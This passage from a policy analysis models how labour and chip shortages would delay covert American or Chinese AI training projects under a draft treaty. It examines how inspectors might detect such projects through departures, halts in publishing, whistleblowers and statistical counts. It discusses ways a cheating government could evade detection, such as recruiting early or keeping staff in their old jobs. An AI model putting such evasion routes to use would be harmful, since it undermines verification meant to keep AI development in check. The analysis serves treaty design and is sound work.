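Software preparation makes the most difference in three of the four cases. For a known recipe, the team's experience therefore matters more than how fast it hires, except in a covert American project. China could save several months by using Nvidia chips, which its engineers already know, if it could spare enough of the chips.

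Model size matters even more in a covert attempt. If the hidden project aimed for 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, the run would take ten times as long. That would add 9 to 17 months to the American run and 12 to 23 months to the Chinese one, more than any single change in the table saves. Skill would still matter, because the larger American run would take about 10 months at 40 percent utilisation and 19 months at 20 percent.

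### Research beyond the frontier

A team that goes beyond the frontier also has to discover what works. Economists often describe such work with a formula that combines two inputs:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is skilled labour. K and L both equal 1 for a project that has all the chips and staff it planned for, so Y also equals 1. The weight α measures how much output depends on computing power at that starting point. If α is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in either input raises output by about half a percent.

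The exponent ρ describes how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is 1, the project can replace lost researchers with extra chips at a fixed rate. If ρ is negative, each input is of little use without the other. If it is very negative, output depends only on the scarcer input, so extra chips do not help a project that is short of researchers.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the project loses 30 percent of its labour but keeps all its chips. At ρ = −1, output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/0.7), or 82 percent of the original. The table gives the other results. Its last two columns show how long the smaller team would take to finish a research programme that takes a full team 12 months.

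| Labour lost | Output at ρ = −1 | Output at ρ = 0.5 | Programme at ρ = −1 | Programme at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 84% | 14.6 months | 14.2 months |
| 70% | 46% | 60% | 26 months | 20 months |

After a moderate loss, ρ hardly matters. After a severe one, it changes the delay from 8 months to 14.

The final training run comes after the research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that its leading company could complete a very large run in 150 days. If the final run took that long, a fully staffed project whose chips were ready would need about 17 months for the research and the final run together. The project would need about 19 months if it lost 30 percent of its labour, and 25 to 31 months if it lost 70 percent.

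L is hard to measure because it depends on researchers' skill as well as their number. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that even very many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If a project loses 30 percent of its staff, including most of the people who choose its experiments, the 70 percent row may describe it better than the 30 percent row.

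The estimate also depends on α, which should roughly equal the share of research money that companies spend on computing, if they spend it efficiently. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessed that this share was between 59 and 75 percent at leading labs. With α at two-thirds, losing 70 percent of labour would leave 56 percent of output at ρ = −1 and 72 percent at ρ = 0.5. The example above may therefore overstate how much losing people would reduce output.

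### Why estimates of ρ disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of how easily AI labs can substitute computing for employees. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Then they looked at how the labs responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If a lab responds by buying much more computing per employee, it can probably substitute one for the other easily.

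By this measure, computing and labour were substitutes. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, the labs used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. At that value, a project that lost 70 percent of its labour would keep 61 percent of its output.

Whitfill and Wu then counted computing in large experiments, because a lab may need to test its ideas at close to the size of its best model. Those models have grown so much that a test of that size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The labs still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if researchers could not do without large tests. With this method, labour and large experiments hardly replaced each other. If so, ρ would be very negative, and a project that lost 70 percent of its labour would keep only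 30 percent of its output.

A state is closer to the first result if it can learn enough from small experiments, and closer to the second if it has to run near-frontier pilots.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments that a lab could run, which the second method is partly meant to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development computing for final training runs in 2024 and 90 percent for experiments. The two estimates may draw the line between research and training in different places. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect, but a ratio that changed over the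 decade could distort both results.

The first result also varies with the data and method. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, the response fell from 2.6 to 1.5 percent. When they calculated the price of computing another way, it fell to 0.9 percent, which implies a slightly negative ρ. The second result stayed near or below zero in every check.

Later work has not produced a better figure. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the 2025 estimate when noting that a shortage of computing for experiments could hold back progress, but does not include this in its own model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that guesses about AI research should take into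 account how often inputs complement each other in the rest of the economy. That is a reason to take negative values seriously, though AI labs may differ from factories.

### Are chips or people the tighter limit?

In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic argues that chips decide the contest between the two countries. The company writes that talent, data and better algorithms all matter, but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It credits Chinese labs with world-class talent and says they lag because they lack chips. As evidence, it cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It argues that talent cannot make up the difference, because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms.

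Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese labs, and in the paper it calls for tighter export controls that would hold them back. The figures may still be right, but the company chose which ones to present. It also concedes that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones through talent, as well as through distillation and gaps in the controls. Skilled people can therefore make up for part of a chip shortage, at least when they have a leader to copy.

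The argument applies poorly to a training run that follows a known recipe, because such a run needs few chips. Even if a project needed 20,000 Ascend 950PR chips to do the work of the 10,000 chips in the open case, that would be less than 3 percent of the 750,000 that Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Once China has enough chips for one run, its total supply matters little, and software causes more of the delay.

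Beyond the frontier, Anthropic's case is much stronger. The paper cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the US government tightened its controls. With equal labour and α = 0.5, a project with an eleventh of the chips would produce 17 percent as much research at ρ = −1 and 42 percent at ρ = 0.5. An American project that lost 70 percent of its people would still produce 46 percent of its original output at ρ = −1 and 60 percent at ρ = 0.5, so it would stay ahead of the Chinese project in both cases.

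Chips separate the two countries more than people do because the countries have very different numbers of chips but similar numbers of experienced people. With α at 0.5, the formula gives chips and people equal weight, so a country with an eleventh of the people would fall as far behind as one with an eleventh of the chips. If a treaty left both countries with the same number of chips, differences in skill would matter more.

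Some researchers see people as a tighter limit than computing. *Resource Democratization* reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who were more concerned about talent and data than about access to computing, with few differences between universities and companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from survey results that computing is not an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress. But it found that researchers who used more computing worried more about getting enough. A breakout team would be among the heaviest users, so the average answer is a poor guide to its needs.

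A better argument that talent matters is that people carry knowledge that would otherwise take computing power to rediscover. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas could reach labs with few chips when researchers change jobs, gossip or reconstruct a rival's method from public information. But if ideas also spread through gossip and publication, a state may not need to hire anyone to get them.

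How much a shortage of people would delay a covert project depends on the project's aim. If it aims only to pass the draft limit, it can finish its training run in one to three months, so recruitment and software take up most of the time. If it aims to go beyond the frontier with a tenth of the chips and 30 percent of the labour of a full project, the 12-month research programme would take more than five years at either value of ρ. With full labour and the same chips, the programme would still take five and a half years at ρ = −1, but only about two years and four months at ρ = 0.5.

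AI agents make this uncertainty much larger. If they raised the hidden project's labour to ten times that of the full human team, and ran on chips from elsewhere, the programme would take five years at ρ = −1 and four months at ρ = 0.5. A government that relied on the limit on chips to stop such a project could therefore be protected for years or for only a few months.

Labs could narrow this range with an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be rough but informed, because they decide every week whether a project is short of staff or chips.

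## How a new training team might be noticed

A shortage of people may delay a secret breakout by months, but the other country can use that time only if its inspectors notice the attempt. Looking for the chips may not be enough, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s is hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that large data centres can be recognised in satellite images by their cooling equipment, but the equipment for a cluster this small looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. One program for finding data centres in satellite images missed every site in its sample that drew less than 10 megawatts, and 1,000 H100s draw about one megawatt. Inspectors therefore also have to watch the people who could use such a cluster.

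### Signs that people leave

None of the signs below proves anything, because each also has an ordinary explanation.

| What the inspector sees | How it fits a secret project | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Several senior engineers leave a lab within weeks of one another | A recruiter took a team that already works well together | They founded a start-up, or a rival hired them |
| Researchers who published every year stop | Their new work is secret | Their lab stopped publishing, they became managers, or the treaty banned their topic |
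| A company with no AI products hires cluster engineers | It is a front for the project | It is building a data centre to run existing models |
| A chipmaker's engineers spend months with an unnamed customer | They are preparing training code | A commercial customer asked for confidentiality |
| One group of staff can no longer travel | The government fears leaks | A new security rule covers the whole industry |

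Group departures are common, as the moves from ByteDance to Tencent show. An inspector could rule out most of them as signs of a new training team by checking whether the people now work at the new employer. Someone who still has no visible job after six months deserves more attention than someone who has changed jobs.

A halt in publishing has revealed a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He could infer this because they had published freely until shortly before. An inspector could infer very little from the same silence at an AI lab that rarely publishes.

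### What the draft agreement would add

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors more than public information. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers working close to banned topics. The treaty body could interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five protect whistleblowers, four use interviews or human intelligence, and only two monitor researchers' employment. Aaron Scher co-wrote both.

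The draft would protect whistleblowers among suppliers, contractors and officials as well as lab staff. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or confine them, and a confidentiality agreement would not bind anyone who reported a violation. Their relatives and close associates would have the same protection.

A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, in which the suspected country has to open a site within 24 hours. Until then, inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving the site. However, the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking an inspection would be suspicious, but the other country would still not know what was inside the site.

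### How reliable interviews and whistleblowers are

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. This ranking is informal, since nobody has tested these methods on a secret AI project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, calling the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

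The chance that a member exposes the project depends heavily on the size of the team and how carefully its members are vetted. If each member had a 2 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, somebody would almost certainly report one the size of GPT-4, on which OpenAI credited 287 people. The chance would be 47 percent for the low-case team of 31, and 25 percent for the team of 14 that might be enough if AI agents helped. If careful vetting cut each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the team of 31 would have only a 6 percent chance of exposure in a year. These figures leave out the builders, suppliers and accountants who might also notice something.

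Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building controlled by inspectors, where staff could talk safely. Ordinary tools for private communication don't protect people if the state is filming them or has compromised their computers. Every visit would last the same time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Staff could also check their employer's declarations there, and might spot a false one even if they hadn't known about the violation. The employer might leave people off its list of relevant staff or send impostors, so inspectors would compare the list with publications and social media.

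Interviews have a similar weakness, because a well-prepared group can agree on a story. The draft lets a researcher's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher is unlikely to report that government with its official in the room. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend neutral settings and guarantees of safety instead. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, though he would fund research into better methods. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

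Direct comparisons of these methods in the United States and China are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. The obstacles the studies describe are probably greater in China. An engineer in Beijing who wanted to report a secret project might be under surveillance and unable to leave the country. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a whistleblower programme with channels able to withstand intense state surveillance could be ready in under a year. However, they have low confidence in most of their estimates and assume political will like America's after the September 11 attacks.

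The United States has more experience rewarding people who report wrongdoing. Its financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But those people report companies, while a secret American training project would probably treat its work as classified, and a government already breaking the treaty might prosecute a whistleblower anyway. A year without reports would therefore be weak evidence that either country was complying, especially China.

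National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from these agencies.

### A worked count

Suppose inspectors track 1,000 engineers, and in a normal year 5 percent of them go quiet: they stop publishing and have no visible employer. That is 50 a year, or about 12 or 13 a quarter. If people go quiet independently of one another, the typical chance variation is about the square root of the expected number. The table shows the effect of a secret project taking 40 more people in one quarter.

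| Engineers tracked | Normal number per quarter | Chance variation | Number with 40 more | Excess divided by chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 52.5 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 11 | 165 | 3.6 |

Among 1,000 engineers, the extra 40 stand out clearly. Among 10,000, they would still be unusual if the inspectors knew the normal rate exactly, but the inspectors probably would not know it. If the true rate were 6.6 percent a year instead of 5, a total of 165 in a quarter would be ordinary. For the total among 1,000 engineers to be ordinary, the true rate would have to be 21 percent a year.

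A smaller team is harder to detect. If 14 people disappeared in one quarter, the count for 1,000 engineers would rise to 26 or 27, which is still unusual, but the count for 10,000 would rise from 125 to 139, which could easily be chance. A recruiter could also spread the 14 over a year. After that year, inspectors tracking 1,000 engineers would have counted 64 people instead of 50, a doubtful result because the yearly count varies by about 7 by chance.

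Tracking fewer people can therefore work better, if they are the ones a new team would need. By the earlier estimate, China's leading labs have about 160 senior people. At the same 5 percent rate, two would go quiet in a normal quarter. The low-case team needs six, which would raise the number to eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more in only about one of every thousand quarters.

All these counts miss a team that stays with its usual employer. A government could ask engineers at an existing lab to work on the hidden cluster while keeping their old jobs and titles. However many did so, none would be counted among those who had gone quiet. Auditors inside the lab might notice that a group's visible work did not fill its time. Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way, but he concedes that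 this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

### False alarms

Some of the signs are already present, although no cap exists. Leading AI staff in China have reportedly needed approval to travel since earlier in 2026, and some American labs publish little about how they train their models. An inspector arriving in 2027 would therefore learn more from a change in these patterns than from the patterns themselves, which would cast suspicion on both countries. For example, if officials kept approving most trips but suddenly refused every request from one lab's infrastructure engineers, the inspector would have a reason to ask about that group.

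The treaty would also disrupt the job and publication patterns that inspectors would be watching. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level once the work became illegal. Most people on the inspectors' list would then change jobs or stop publishing at about the same time. If 500 of the 1,000 engineers did so in the first quarter, another 40 would be easy to miss. Inspectors might need a year or two of stable data before the counts became useful, so a government planning to cheat would benefit from recruiting early.

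Even a fairly good sign will mostly produce false alarms if secret projects are rare. Suppose the chance that a project is under way in a given year is 2 percent, and a sign appears in 80 percent of years with a project and 10 percent of years without one. When inspectors see the sign, the chance of a real project is then only 14 percent. If they also see an independent sign of the same quality, the chance rises to 57 percent. This increase depends on the signs being independent. When a lab closes, its engineers leave together and stop publishing, so the departures and the lack of publications would count as one sign. A departure combined with an unexplained purchase of chips would be much stronger evidence.

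### Warning time and the cost to researchers

In the fastest Chinese covert case, the project gathers its team and chips in two months and has a working model 5.3 months after it starts. A quarterly count would reveal the missing team at the end of the third month, leaving 2.3 months to respond. A monthly count could reveal it after the first month, when about 15 of the 31 engineers had gone quiet compared with the usual four, leaving 4.3 months. Either count would help only if the engineers left their jobs, were on the list and had no convincing cover story. The other country would also spend some of that time asking questions and arguing about an inspection.

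To get this warning, governments would have to watch many people who had done nothing wrong. If the list had 10,000 engineers, about 500 would go quiet in a normal year because of illness, a new baby or a career change, and officials might question all of them. If it had 160 people, about eight would go quiet each year for these reasons.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. But they argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and they propose narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their answer will persuade only people who share their view of superintelligence. It also does little to reassure researchers in China, where the agency holding the list of researchers could use the treaty to justify travel limits that the government wanted anyway.

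In the United States, the greater danger is that officials would single out researchers from China, many of whom already feel profiled. Profiling would also misdirect inspectors. A secret American project would mostly recruit citizens with security clearances, so a Chinese inspector who concentrated on Chinese-born engineers in California would be watching some of the people least likely to join it. American officials who watched the same engineers might catch someone leaving for a Chinese project, but they would also give others a reason to leave.

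Inspectors could avoid much of this harm by selecting people to track by their experience, such as having led part of a large training run, and not by birthplace or ancestry. They could record only each person's employer and country of work, and ask for an interview only when other evidence pointed to the same group. A list of a few hundred senior people in the two countries would give most of the warning that a list of 10,000 would, while exposing far fewer people to suspicion.
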